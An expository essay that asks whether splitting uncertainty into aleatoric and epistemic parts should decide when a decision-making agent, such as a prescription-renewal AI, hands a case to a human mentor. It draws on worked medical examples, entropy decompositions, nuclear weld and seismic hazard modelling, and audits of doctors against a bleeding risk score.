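# Whether the aleatoric-epistemic distinction matters for deciding to defer

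## Deferring, expected loss and the two kinds of uncertainty

A system that makes decisions under uncertainty can sometimes pass a case to someone else instead of deciding it. Software that sorts medical images can leave a doubtful scan to a radiologist, and a program that renews prescriptions can send an unusual request to a doctor. The *agent* is the system facing the case, and the *mentor* is the person or system it can pass the case to. To *defer* is to let the mentor decide, for a fee that represents the mentor's time and the delay. A *deference rule* determines when the agent defers, based on the information it has.

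The word "mentor" is used here as in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes a cautious learning agent that can defer to a mentor at any step and let the mentor choose the action. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that a high-stakes system should have a mentor, a designated supervisor it can ask, because most algorithms that learn while acting rely on trial and error, which is tolerable only where every mistake can be repaired.

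Utah is already running a pilot in which an AI agent processes renewals of 192 drugs prescribed for chronic conditions. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an agent is safe only if it halts and sends the case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold. About two thirds of the 136 US prescribers in the paper's survey would not permit AI prescribing without that mechanism.

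An agent may have low confidence because the outcome is noisy, as a coin toss is, or because it hasn't learned enough about cases of this kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, grant that the source of uncertainty "might actually be irrelevant" for an agent that has to decide one way or the other. They add that agents often don't have to, since they may be able to refuse the case, delay it, or collect information. An agent with a mentor can refuse, so the usual argument for ignoring the source doesn't apply to it. That doesn't show that its deference rule must take the source into account.

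### Two patients with the same risk

Suppose an agent reads a patient's record and then either treats the patient or withholds treatment. The loss from treating is 1 if the patient reacts badly to the drug and 0 otherwise. The loss from withholding is always 0.4, because the illness continues.

The agent uses everything it has learned to form a *predictive distribution*, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes of this case. The *expected loss* of a choice is the average of its losses, weighted by those probabilities. If the agent puts the chance of a bad reaction at 30%, treating has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30. That is less than 0.40, so an agent deciding on its own treats.

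The probabilities in this average are the chooser's own, which is why Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, call it *subjective* expected loss. They stress that the choice that minimises it is best according to the chooser's beliefs, which may not match reality. A mentor with different information has different probabilities, and may therefore assign a different expected loss to the same treatment of the same patient.

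Take two patients. In case A, the agent has seen thousands of records identical to the patient's, and 30% of those patients reacted badly. In case B, the patient's record is of a new kind. The agent has reason to think that the reaction rate for such patients is either 0 or 60%, with equal probability. The chance that this patient reacts is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The predictive distribution is the same in both cases, and so is every expected loss computed from it.

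Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same effect with coins. A coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias could be anything both get a predictive probability of one half for heads, because averaging over the possible biases removes the difference between them. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who held that not knowing the chances differs from knowing that they are equal.

### Noise and ignorance

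*Aleatoric uncertainty* is the part of an agent's uncertainty that it treats as noise, and that would remain even if it knew the parameters of its model. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the part that comes from not knowing which model or parameter value is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of purely epistemic uncertainty is the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might call it fifty-fifty, as they would a coin toss, but they could find the answer in a dictionary.

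In the medical example, the parameter is the reaction rate. The agent knows this rate in case A, so all the uncertainty there is aleatoric. Case B involves both kinds of uncertainty, because learning the rate would not always settle the outcome. If the rate is 60%, for example, four in ten such patients are still unharmed.

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty statistically, as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, and epistemic uncertainty as whatever else makes a prediction uncertain. This ties the noise to the inputs (here, the record), whereas the other definition ties it to the model's parameters. The two definitions agree for both patients. *The split* means dividing the total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, a practice that machine learning took from risk analysis and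 reliability engineering.

### The entropy split

The usual way to put numbers on the two parts starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For an outcome that happens with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. Write Y for the outcome (whether the patient reacts) and θ for the unknown parameter (the reaction rate). The split is then

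H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ).

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the agent's predictive distribution. The aleatoric term, E[H(Y | θ)], is the average of the entropies the outcome would have under each possible value of the parameter, weighted by the agent's probabilities for those values. The remainder is the epistemic term, I(Y; θ), the mutual information between outcome and parameter. It measures how far the entropy of the outcome would fall, on average, if the agent learned the parameter. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace this reading of the formula to work by Gal in 2016 and 2017, which drew on a 2011 method by Houlsby and colleagues for choosing which data to label.

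For both patients the total uncertainty is H(0.3) = 0.881 bits. In case A only one rate is possible, so the average entropy with the rate known is also 0.881 bits and the mutual information is zero. In case B the entropy is 0 if the rate is 0 and H(0.6) = 0.971 bits if the rate is 60%. The average, 0.485 bits, is the aleatoric part, and the epistemic part is 0.881 − 0.485 = 0.396 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the 0.396 bits also measures how much the agent can expect to learn about the rate from the outcome. Before treatment, the agent considers two rates equally likely, so its entropy over the rate is 1 bit. A bad reaction, which has probability 0.3, would prove that the rate is 60%, leaving no uncertainty. No reaction would only lower the probability of the 60% rate from one half to 2/7, leaving an entropy of 0.863 bits. The expected entropy after the outcome is therefore 0.7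 × 0.863 = 0.604 bits, and 1 − 0.604 = 0.396. In case A, the agent has already seen thousands of outcomes and would learn almost nothing from one more.

The 0.485 bits in case B is an average over two possible worlds and matches neither, since the actual noise is either 0 or 0.971 bits. Bickford Smith and colleagues complain that writers use "aleatoric" for three quantities that can differ a good deal: the average term in the formula, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the spread in the data themselves.

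Bits also don't measure harm. Entropy is an expected loss, but for a different task, in which an agent announces a probability and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. An agent that has to announce a number, with squared error as the penalty, should measure its uncertainty by variance instead. By that measure, Case B has a total uncertainty of 0.21, of which 0.12 is aleatoric and 0.09 epistemic.

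*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of both versions. For any loss, the total uncertainty is the expected loss of the agent's prediction, and the aleatoric part is the expected loss of the best predictor that uses the same inputs and knows the true parameter. The epistemic part is the difference between them, called the *regret*. Under the logarithmic penalty, the expected regret is the mutual information, and under squared error it is the variance of the predicted mean. The agent with the patient faces neither penalty. It has to treat or withhold treatment, and it cannot compare 0.396 bits with a fee measured in units of loss.

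### Two mentors and a fee

Suppose deferring adds 0.05 to the loss. Whether the agent should defer depends largely on who it defers to, and the example considers two possible people.

The *rate mentor* knows the true reaction rate for this kind of record, perhaps from a registry the agent has never seen, but knows nothing more about the individual patient. In case B, this mentor knows whether the rate is 0% or 60%. In case A, the rate is 30%, which the agent already knows.

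The *bedside mentor* looks at the patient and sees a sign, absent from the record, that shows whether this particular patient will react. The agent would never find that sign, however many records of this kind it studied.

Both mentors have the same losses as the agent, and each chooses the option with the lowest expected loss given what he or she knows. The agent knows which mentor is on call but not what that mentor would find. Whether deferring to a mentor is worth the 0.05 depends on how often the mentor's knowledge would change the choice between treating and withholding, and on how much loss each change would save.

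### Why a designer might defer only in case B

Deferring is worth the fee only if somebody else can do better than the agent. Noise is, by definition, what remains when there is nothing more to know, so it seems that nobody can resolve it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a fair coin toss, which no further context or training data would let a language model predict better than 50% of the time. If the 30% in case A is like the coin, a mentor can only repeat it, and the agent gains nothing for its fee. In case B, the agent lacks a fact that someone else may have. On this view, the designer should measure the epistemic part and let only that trigger the handover.

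In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) build a rule of this type for predictors that may abstain. The predictor computes its expected regret on the input and answers unless that regret exceeds a fixed cost of rejection. They compare this rule with two older ones, a classical rule that assumes the true distribution is known and rejects on noise, and a Bayesian rule that rejects on total uncertainty. With regret measured in bits, the regret rule answers in case A and abstains in case B at any rejection cost below 0.396. Total uncertainty is 0.881 bits in both cases, so a rule based on it must treat the two patients alike.

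The designer can also point to active learning, where the distinction has been useful. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label for training. Gruber and colleagues report experiments in which labelling the examples with high epistemic uncertainty beat both random choice and choice by entropy, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. Asking a mentor is much like asking for a label, except that an agent defers to make the present case go well, whereas a label in active learning serves to improve the model on future cases. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, similarly separates choosing what to label, where epistemic uncertainty is relevant, from predicting an outcome, where the total is relevant because both kinds are reasons to doubt a prediction.

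Clinicians seem to find the distinction natural. LaRocco and colleagues described two low-confidence cases to their respondents without naming the kinds of uncertainty. In one, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them. In the other, the training data rarely contained patients with this profile. Of the respondents, 59.8% said the two cases called for a fundamentally different approach, and 22.7% would have approached both the same way. For the case with several defensible drugs, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options. For the rare profile, 36.9% wanted that summary, and 46.9% preferred to see the clinical data with no recommendation.

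That is decent evidence that the kind of uncertainty matters to a mentor who has already received a case, at least among respondents mostly from one university hospital system. It is weak evidence about when to defer, because in both vignettes the agent had already escalated, and low confidence of either kind triggered the escalation.

Other designers use different rules. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which deals with the sentiment of written reviews, nearly reverses the rule. Its guidelines send inputs with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty to a human reviewer, because people may legitimately disagree about them, and queue inputs with the opposite pattern for more training data. Case A would go to a person under that scheme. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for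 Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving agent considers both kinds of uncertainty when deciding whether to ask an expert, so either patient could prompt a request.

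## The engineering argument that the split is the modeller's choice

A designer has to decide how much of the agent's uncertainty is noise before applying any of these rules. That was easy for the two patients because the example already specified a parameter, the reaction rate. But engineers who assess the safety of bridges and reactors have to choose their own models, and since at least the 1990s they have argued about whether the line between noise and ignorance is a fact about the system or a product of the model.

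### Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's argument

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric (engineers usually write "aleatory") if the modeller foresees no such possibility.

Which uncertainties a modeller can reduce depends in turn on the model and its measurements. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the paper's view that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", and that an uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. If so, the label depends on the model and its purpose. In *Position*, a critique of both terms as applied to chatbots, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) report the conclusion more strongly. On their reading, the label is the modeller's subjective choice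 and serves only to show other people which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen would still keep the labels, because they think the distinction often matters. Engineers who sort the uncertainties within a model can see which ones further work could reduce. If they sort them wrongly, they may miss how shared ignorance makes separate failures depend on one another.

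### A crack in a weld

How fast a crack spreads through a weld depends on local conditions, such as the copper content of the metal and the geometry of the flaw. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of lecture slides on reactor risk, gives two ways to model these conditions. An analyst can treat them as noise, with a statistical distribution across welds, or as facts that the analyst doesn't know but somebody could in principle establish. The appropriate model depends on the question, particularly on whether it concerns a randomly sampled location or a specific one.

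Case A has the same ambiguity. The agent is certain of the 30%, but that is a group frequency, and the decision concerns one person. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that pooling data from many plants increases confidence in the estimate for the whole population of plants, but not necessarily in the estimate for the plant under study.

### Relabelling the inputs of a model

An engineer might accept that the labels are ambiguous but argue that they don't matter. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) tested that argument in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, as part of a US Department of Energy programme on extending the life of nuclear plants. They modelled a stress corrosion crack that starts and grows in a weld in the pipe connected to a reactor's pressuriser. The model's output is the pressure at which the weld would rupture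 when it is 60 years old. Most of the model is deterministic physics, and the uncertainty comes from its inputs, such as the residual stress that welding leaves in the metal. The usual definitions give little guidance on whether such an input is random or merely unknown.

They ran the model with seven sets of labels. Each input kept the same probability distribution, and only its label changed. One set made all the main inputs aleatoric, another made them all epistemic, and the other five mixed the two. (An eighth run treated the parameters of two input distributions as uncertain.) Each run used two nested loops. The outer loop drew a value for every epistemic input, and for each draw the inner loop drew values for the aleatoric inputs. With 3,000 draws in each loop, this produced nine million rupture pressures per run.

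When Unwin and colleagues pooled the nine million results of each run, the distributions were virtually identical. This was inevitable because pooling ignores which loop a value came from. Outputs that keep the loops apart did differ between runs. One was the rupture pressure averaged over the inner loop, which gives a separate average for each outer draw. A cautious engineer might base a decision on the value that this average has a 95% probability of exceeding. That value differed by more than 30 MPa between runs, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 MPa. Percentiles also differed, though the lowest were hard to compare because about 17% of the simulated welds had cracked right through and had a rupture pressure of zero.

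A simplified example shows why the labels have this effect. Suppose a single input determines whether the rupture pressure is 30 or 70 MPa, with equal probability. If that input is noise, the engineer averages over it and gets 50 MPa, with no uncertainty about the average. If the input is unknown, the average is either 30 or 70 MPa, and a cautious engineer plans for 30. The overall distribution of outcomes is the same under both labels.

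Unwin and colleagues concluded that engineers who believe the two kinds of uncertainty really are conceptually different may need a more consistent and defensible basis for assigning inputs to them. The size of the effect is specific to this weld and these outputs. But any summary that averages over noise and then takes a percentile over ignorance can shift when the modeller relabels an influential input, whereas an expected loss doesn't, because it uses the pooled distribution.

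### Earthquake hazard

Seismologists had a similar dispute over a procedure from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which recommended that analysts keep the two kinds of uncertainty strictly separate and show users the epistemic part in full. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter by a US panel that reviewed the procedure, considers whether the separation is clear and whether anyone needs it.

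A hazard curve gives, for each strength of shaking, the chance that a site will experience at least that much. Each candidate model of the faults and the ground has its own curve. The average of these curves is the mean hazard curve, and their percentiles, including the median, are the *fractile* curves. The panel compared two ways of modelling a site in the eastern United States. In one, earthquakes strike at random throughout a region at a constant rate. In the other, earthquakes come from faults whose number is uncertain, as are each fault's location, extent and state of stress. Because scientists know little about such faults, the two models give about the same mean hazard, but the epistemic part of the uncertainty is much larger in the model with faults.

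Some invented figures show how that can happen. Suppose the chance of damaging shaking next year is 1% in the random model. In the fault model, there is a 10% probability that an active fault runs near the site, and that chance is 10% with such a fault and zero without one. The mean is 1% in both models, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The median is also 1% in the random model. In the fault model, the median is zero, because the analyst is 90% sure that there is no fault, and the 95th percentile is 10%.

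A builder who goes by the median will therefore take precautions or skip them depending on which of two legitimate models the analyst used. Preferring the median was common practice, and SSHAC mentioned the median's stability as a reason. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic, and SSHAC itself had called it "somewhat arbitrary".

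But the panel didn't think the mean hazard is always enough. Citing 1995 work by Veneziano, it argued that a decision should rest on the mean if the mean will stay constant over the life of the project. If research is likely to change it, the builder should allow for that, since a rise above the regulatory limit may force an expensive retrofit and a fall saves little. The builder then needs to consider how much of the total uncertainty researchers might explain in future, and the amount labelled epistemic in today's model doesn't indicate this. The panel used a bet on a coin to show how irrelevant the label can be. The uncertainty is all aleatoric before the toss and all epistemic afterwards, while the result is still hidden, but a rational person bets the same way in both cases.

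More recently, seismologists have reclassified a large part of the noise in their models. Ground-motion models predict how strongly the ground will shake at a site, and recordings scatter widely around the predictions. *Ergodic* models treat this scatter as random variability that could occur anywhere. Some of it is systematic, though. For example, a site on soft ground may amplify every earthquake that reaches it. *Non-ergodic* models therefore give each source, path and site its own correction. *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021) puts their aleatoric variance at 60 to 70% below that of ergodic models. *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models* (2021) reports a consistent figure, a reduction of about 40% in the aleatoric standard deviation, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 64% in the variance.

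At first, the new model only reclassifies this scatter as epistemic uncertainty, because nobody knows a site's correction until instruments have recorded earthquakes there. The *Overview* therefore recommends checking that the two kinds of uncertainty together are about as large in a non-ergodic model as in an ergodic one. Douglas (2017), in *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction*, shows the reclassification in an animated lecture slide. Recordings then reduce the total. In the example calculations of *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California* (2021), the non-ergodic model has less epistemic uncertainty with recordings from the site than with only regional information. For rarer levels of shaking, switching to a non-ergodic model can change the mean ground motion by a factor of two to four.

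These results limit how much of the split the modeller can choose. If sites had no lasting peculiarities, recordings from one site would scatter as widely as recordings from many, and the site corrections would explain nothing. These effects exist whether or not a modeller chooses to look for them. The weld study was different, because Unwin and colleagues changed only the labels, and no measurement of the weld could have shown that any of their seven sets was wrong.

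### Extra features and larger model classes

Machine learning has its own version of the site correction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of data points that overlap when the learner is given only one feature. Even the best predictor can't classify points in the overlap with certainty, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes this uncertainty. They add that extra features generally increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

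The *model class*, the set of models the learner can choose from, also matters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a learner that assumes noise-free data and keeps every rule that fits all the examples so far. Each rule is a rectangle, with positive points inside and negative points outside. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all the remaining rules give the same label to two of three new points. When the designer also allows tilted rectangles, each of the three points gets conflicting labels. The examples are unchanged, and because this setting has no noise, all the added uncertainty is epistemic.

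A designer can also move all of an agent's uncertainty between the aleatoric and epistemic categories without changing any prediction. In case A, the entropy split classed all 0.881 bits as aleatoric because the model's only parameter was the known reaction rate. The designer could instead give each patient a separate parameter, which is 1 if that patient will react to the drug and 0 if not. The agent believes that 30% of patients have the value 1, so its probability of a reaction is still 0.3. But an agent that knew this patient's parameter would know the outcome, so the average entropy with the parameter known is zero and all 0.881 bits are epistemic.

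Both models fit the thousands of past records equally well. Yet Franc and Paplham's regret rule answers under the first model and abstains under the rewritten one at any rejection cost below 0.881 bits.

### What counts as irreducible

If a designer fits a straight line to a curved relation between input and outcome, the line will miss the curve even with unlimited data. Kirchhof and colleagues use this leftover error, known as *model bias*, to distinguish two schools. The Bayes-optimality school defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains in the best model of the chosen class, so it counts the bias as aleatoric. The data-uncertainty school includes only the uncertainty that no model could remove given these inputs, so it counts the bias as reducible, because the designer could fit a curve instead. Gruber and colleagues' definition belongs to the second school because it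 ties noise to the inputs. The entropy split fits the first school better because its aleatoric term is an average over models in the chosen class.

Many methods define epistemic uncertainty as what remains of the total after subtracting the aleatoric part, so people who disagree about one also disagree about the other. The disagreement matters in practice because classifying a model's bias as noise gives the designer no reason to try a better model.

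Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic" means, as Kirchhof and colleagues show with a small example. A learner has to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, and training has ruled out every value except 0 and 1. The two remaining models are each certain of opposite outcomes. If the learner considers them equally likely, the entropy split gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, the maximum for such an outcome. Another definition, which Kirchhof and colleagues take from Wimmer and colleagues, depends on how many models are still possible. Only two remain out of a continuum, so on that definition the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. A third school measures epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, which can't be determined from the example.

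A learner that has ruled out nothing and considers every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely also has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. The average entropy over all those chances is 0.721 bits, which leaves 0.279 bits for the epistemic part. This learner therefore has much less epistemic uncertainty than the one with two models left if we measure it by mutual information, but the most possible by Wimmer and colleagues' definition. Depending on the definition, a rule that defers when epistemic uncertainty is high could hand over either learner's case and keep the other's. Case B, with its two candidate rates, was the designer's ideal example of a case to hand over, but counting the models that remain would make it a case of near-certainty.

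### Physical chance and fixed models

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, hold that some things are random whatever anybody believes, even if modellers disagree. For them, aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the structure, and epistemic uncertainty belongs to the observer who analyses it. For example, the wind on a building varies no matter who studies it, but the observer lacks knowledge of its long-term statistics, which more data will supply.

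It is hard to say which variation belongs to the structure. Li and colleagues include randomness in material properties. Strength varies among beams from a given supplier, but a beam already in the building has one strength, which somebody could test. The weld example drew the same distinction between a random location and a specific one. Unwin and colleagues remark that, at least outside the quantum domain, irreducibility is more a matter of practicality than of principle.

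Quantum events may well be random for everyone, in which case every correct model has some noise that no information could remove. But the noise term in an engineer's or a learning agent's model also includes the effects of unmeasured factors such as copper content and soft ground. Even if physical chance made part of that term irreducible for everyone, the analyst could not infer from this which part.

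Hüllermeier and Waegeman offer a better defence of the split by fixing the inputs, the possible outcomes, the model class and the process that generates the data. The learner can then reduce its uncertainty only by seeing more examples. If the model class contains the truth, unlimited examples lead the learner to the best predictor, and the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. This makes the split definite and also deals with the rewritten case A, because past records can't teach the agent a parameter that belongs to one new patient. But "irreducible" now means irreducible by more records of the same kind, so examining the patient doesn't count as a way to reduce uncertainty.

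Fixing the setting doesn't fully settle the split, either. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that their two contradictory models arise within the same fixed setting. They also discuss a chatbot whose input is the conversation so far. That text leaves some uncertainty about the right answer, which nothing can reduce while the text stays the same. But the chatbot can ask the user another question, which lengthens the text without changing the model or the set of possible inputs.

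They describe this with an argument that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, following Faber, made about engineering models that take in information step by step. The uncertainty is epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, and aleatoric after that unless the agent thinks of a new question. On this account, the label follows from the decision about whether to ask, so a deference rule that uses the label to make that decision is circular.

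### Why engineers keep the labels

Despite all this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the distinction as generally accepted and useful in practice. Li and colleagues give a calculation that shows part of the reason. A structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Let the strength have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, with both normally distributed. The probability of failure is

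Φ(−(50 − 20) / √(10² + 4²)) = 0.0027,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All of that is aleatoric. But the engineer has only estimated the means and standard deviations. If the true mean strength could be anywhere from 45 to 55, for instance, the probability of failure could be anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.010. Li and colleagues recommend finding out which parameters move the result most and collecting data on those first.

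The split is useful here because the engineer has already settled on a model and knows what a test could measure. The National Academies panel likewise found SSHAC's analysis of epistemic uncertainty most useful while experts were still comparing models and weighing the value of data, and much less useful for the final decision. Kirchhof and colleagues accept the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for choosing which examples to label in training, provided that writers define them each time. Li and colleagues consider it crucial to treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately, but admit that it is still difficult to tell them apart while building a model.

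### Reducible by whom

A label that depends on a frame of reference can still be correct. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Similarly, the label "aleatoric" can be true or false once somebody has specified the model, the inputs, who would try to learn more and how.

Deference rules usually leave out the mentor to whom the agent would defer. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen define uncertainty as aleatoric when the modeller sees no possibility of reducing it. The designer of a medical agent may see none, because no number of further records would improve the prediction for a particular patient. The label "aleatoric" is then correct for the agent, its inputs and its training data, but it doesn't describe what a mentor knows.

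The panel's coin illustrates the difference. Somebody betting alone should accept the same odds before and after the toss, because their probability of heads is one half both times. Before the toss there is no result to ask about, but once the coin has landed, a bystander may have seen it, and the bettor would do well to pay a small fee to ask.

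## Mentors who see what the agent cannot

The bystander's only advantage over the bettor is having seen how this particular coin landed. The bystander doesn't understand coins any better or have more experience with them. A mentor may have the same kind of advantage over an agent, and the usual distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty leaves it out.

### Three ways to reduce uncertainty

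There are three ways to reduce an agent's uncertainty about a case. The agent can see more data of the same kind, as when the medical agent reads more records with known outcomes. Its designer can choose a better model class, which might let the agent represent a pattern it couldn't before, such as a drug that does harm only in combination with another. Or someone can make a new observation of the case, for example by examining the patient.

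In the usual aleatoric-epistemic split, the epistemic part is uncertainty about the model's parameter, which more records would reduce. Researchers disagree about whether the error from a poor model class counts as noise. A new observation of the case changes the agent's inputs, so a split computed from the old inputs can't reflect it.

Mentors can help in all three ways. The rate mentor has seen more data. A specialist has, in effect, a better model class if they read the same record as the agent but recognise a pattern that the agent's model can't express. The bedside mentor has made a new observation.

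### Expected uncertainty reduction

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers a definition of reducible uncertainty that specifies how the agent would reduce it. Let z be the unknown outcome, a an action, and ℓ(a, z) the loss from taking that action when the outcome is z. After n observations, the agent has the predictive distribution pₙ. Its uncertainty is the expected loss of the action that looks best under that distribution:

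h[pₙ] = minₐ E[ℓ(a, z)], where z follows pₙ.

For both patients, h is 0.30, the expected loss of treating. If the agent instead faces the logarithmic penalty, h is the entropy, 0.881 bits.

Now suppose the agent gathers m new observations. A *policy*, written π, determines how it gathers them, for instance which records it requests or which test it orders. The *expected uncertainty reduction* is

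EUR(π, m) = h[pₙ] − E[h[pₙ₊ₘ]],

where pₙ₊ₘ is the predictive distribution after the new observations, and the average runs over the observations that the policy would really produce. The result depends on the loss, which fixes h, on the learning method, which turns observations into predictions, and on the policy. The learning method is the one the agent actually uses, however crude, so an observation that the agent can't process reduces nothing.

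As m grows without limit, the expected reduction becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the rest is the irreducible part. Both generally depend on the policy. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe a restricted setting in which this dependence disappears. There, the agent collects more data of the same kind under ideal conditions: the policy only chooses which inputs to label and covers them densely, the model class contains the truth, and the agent updates exactly by Bayes' rule.

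In Case B, this policy leads back to the entropy split, because unlimited further records would reveal the reaction rate. The expected fall in entropy is therefore the 0.396 bits that the split counts as epistemic. But entropy would rise if the rate turned out to be 60%, because the outcome would then be harder to predict than the agent had thought.

Bickford Smith and colleagues write about gathering data and don't discuss handing over decisions, but their definition allows a policy of asking a particular mentor about a particular patient. A single answer from the bedside mentor settles the outcome, so in case A it removes all 0.881 bits of uncertainty. The 30% of patients who would react then lose 0.4 each because the drug is withheld, and the rest lose nothing, so the expected loss falls from 0.30 to 0.12. A policy of reading more records would leave it at almost exactly 0.30.

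An agent that asks its mentor a question processes the answer with its own learning method, but an agent that lets the mentor both observe and decide relies on the mentor's judgement. Also, h is the loss that the chooser expects, which may differ from the loss that follows. A mentor can become more certain after an observation and decide worse because of it. Bickford Smith and colleagues give a warning about models that also applies to mentors: a model's own uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether to trust it, and somebody has to check its predictions against outcomes.

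### Doctors and a risk score

An expert may know something that an algorithm doesn't and still make worse predictions. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome Y that is the sum of two quantities and some noise:

Y = X + U + ε₁.

The algorithm predicts Y from X alone, as accurately as X allows. The expert sees both X and U but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise. For some distributions of these quantities, the algorithm is much more accurate than the expert. Simply comparing their accuracy would not reveal that the expert's prediction contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

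Alur and colleagues therefore designed a test that uses pairs of cases with identical inputs. An algorithm restricted to those inputs cannot tell the two cases apart, so an expert who reliably does must be using something else. The test swaps the expert's two decisions within each pair with probability one half, and repeats this to produce many artificial datasets. If the expert's decisions contain no extra information, the real dataset should have about as many errors as the artificial ones. If it has fewer errors than nearly all of them, chance is an unlikely explanation.

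They applied the test to 3,617 patients who arrived with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score from 0 to 23 based on nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. About 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome, meaning that they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days.

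The table compares the doctors with rules that admit everyone above a given score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with adverse outcomes whom the doctors or the rule admitted, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom they sent home.

| Who decides | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
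| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Accuracy treats an unnecessary admission as being as bad as sending home a patient who is about to bleed dangerously, and by that measure the doctors do badly. But on these figures, they cause less total loss than the most accurate rule if missing such a patient is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission.

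Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, there were 44 in which the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. In 42 of these pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome, so swapping their decisions would have increased the number of errors. Swapping would have reduced it in the other 2. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. The result may also understate what the doctors knew, since a doctor who admits both patients as a precaution could still have a good idea which of them is sicker.

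The extra information may include what medication the patient takes. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't take them into account. The electronic record may not mention them, but a doctor can ask the patient.

The data have a weakness, because an urgent procedure in hospital counts as an adverse outcome, and admitting a patient gives that outcome a chance to occur. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that they can see whether discharged patients come back. These facts reduce the problem, as they claim, but probably don't remove it, because a patient who might have had a procedure in hospital but recovered at home still counts as a correct discharge.

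### Finding the cases where a mentor helps

A designer also needs to know which patients the doctors can help with. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, grouped 2,893 of the same patients by their nine inputs and got 669 groups. Most groups had only a handful of patients, too few to measure a doctor's contribution group by group.

They solved this by forming larger groups of patients whose inputs differ in ways that are almost useless to any algorithm in a chosen class. Formally, a group is *indistinguishable* if, for every model f in the class, the covariance within the group between the prediction f(X) and the outcome Y is at most a small number α in absolute value.

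Under this definition, no model in the class can have a mean squared error below Var(Y) − 2α within a group, so none can do much better than predicting the group's average for everyone. A straight line fitted to predict the outcome from the expert's judgement, Ŷ, reduces the error below Var(Y) by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). If the covariance is zero, the line is flat and its prediction doesn't depend on the judgement. The judgements lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4 and the reduction is at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)². If the reduction exceeds 2α, the line predicts better than every model in the class.

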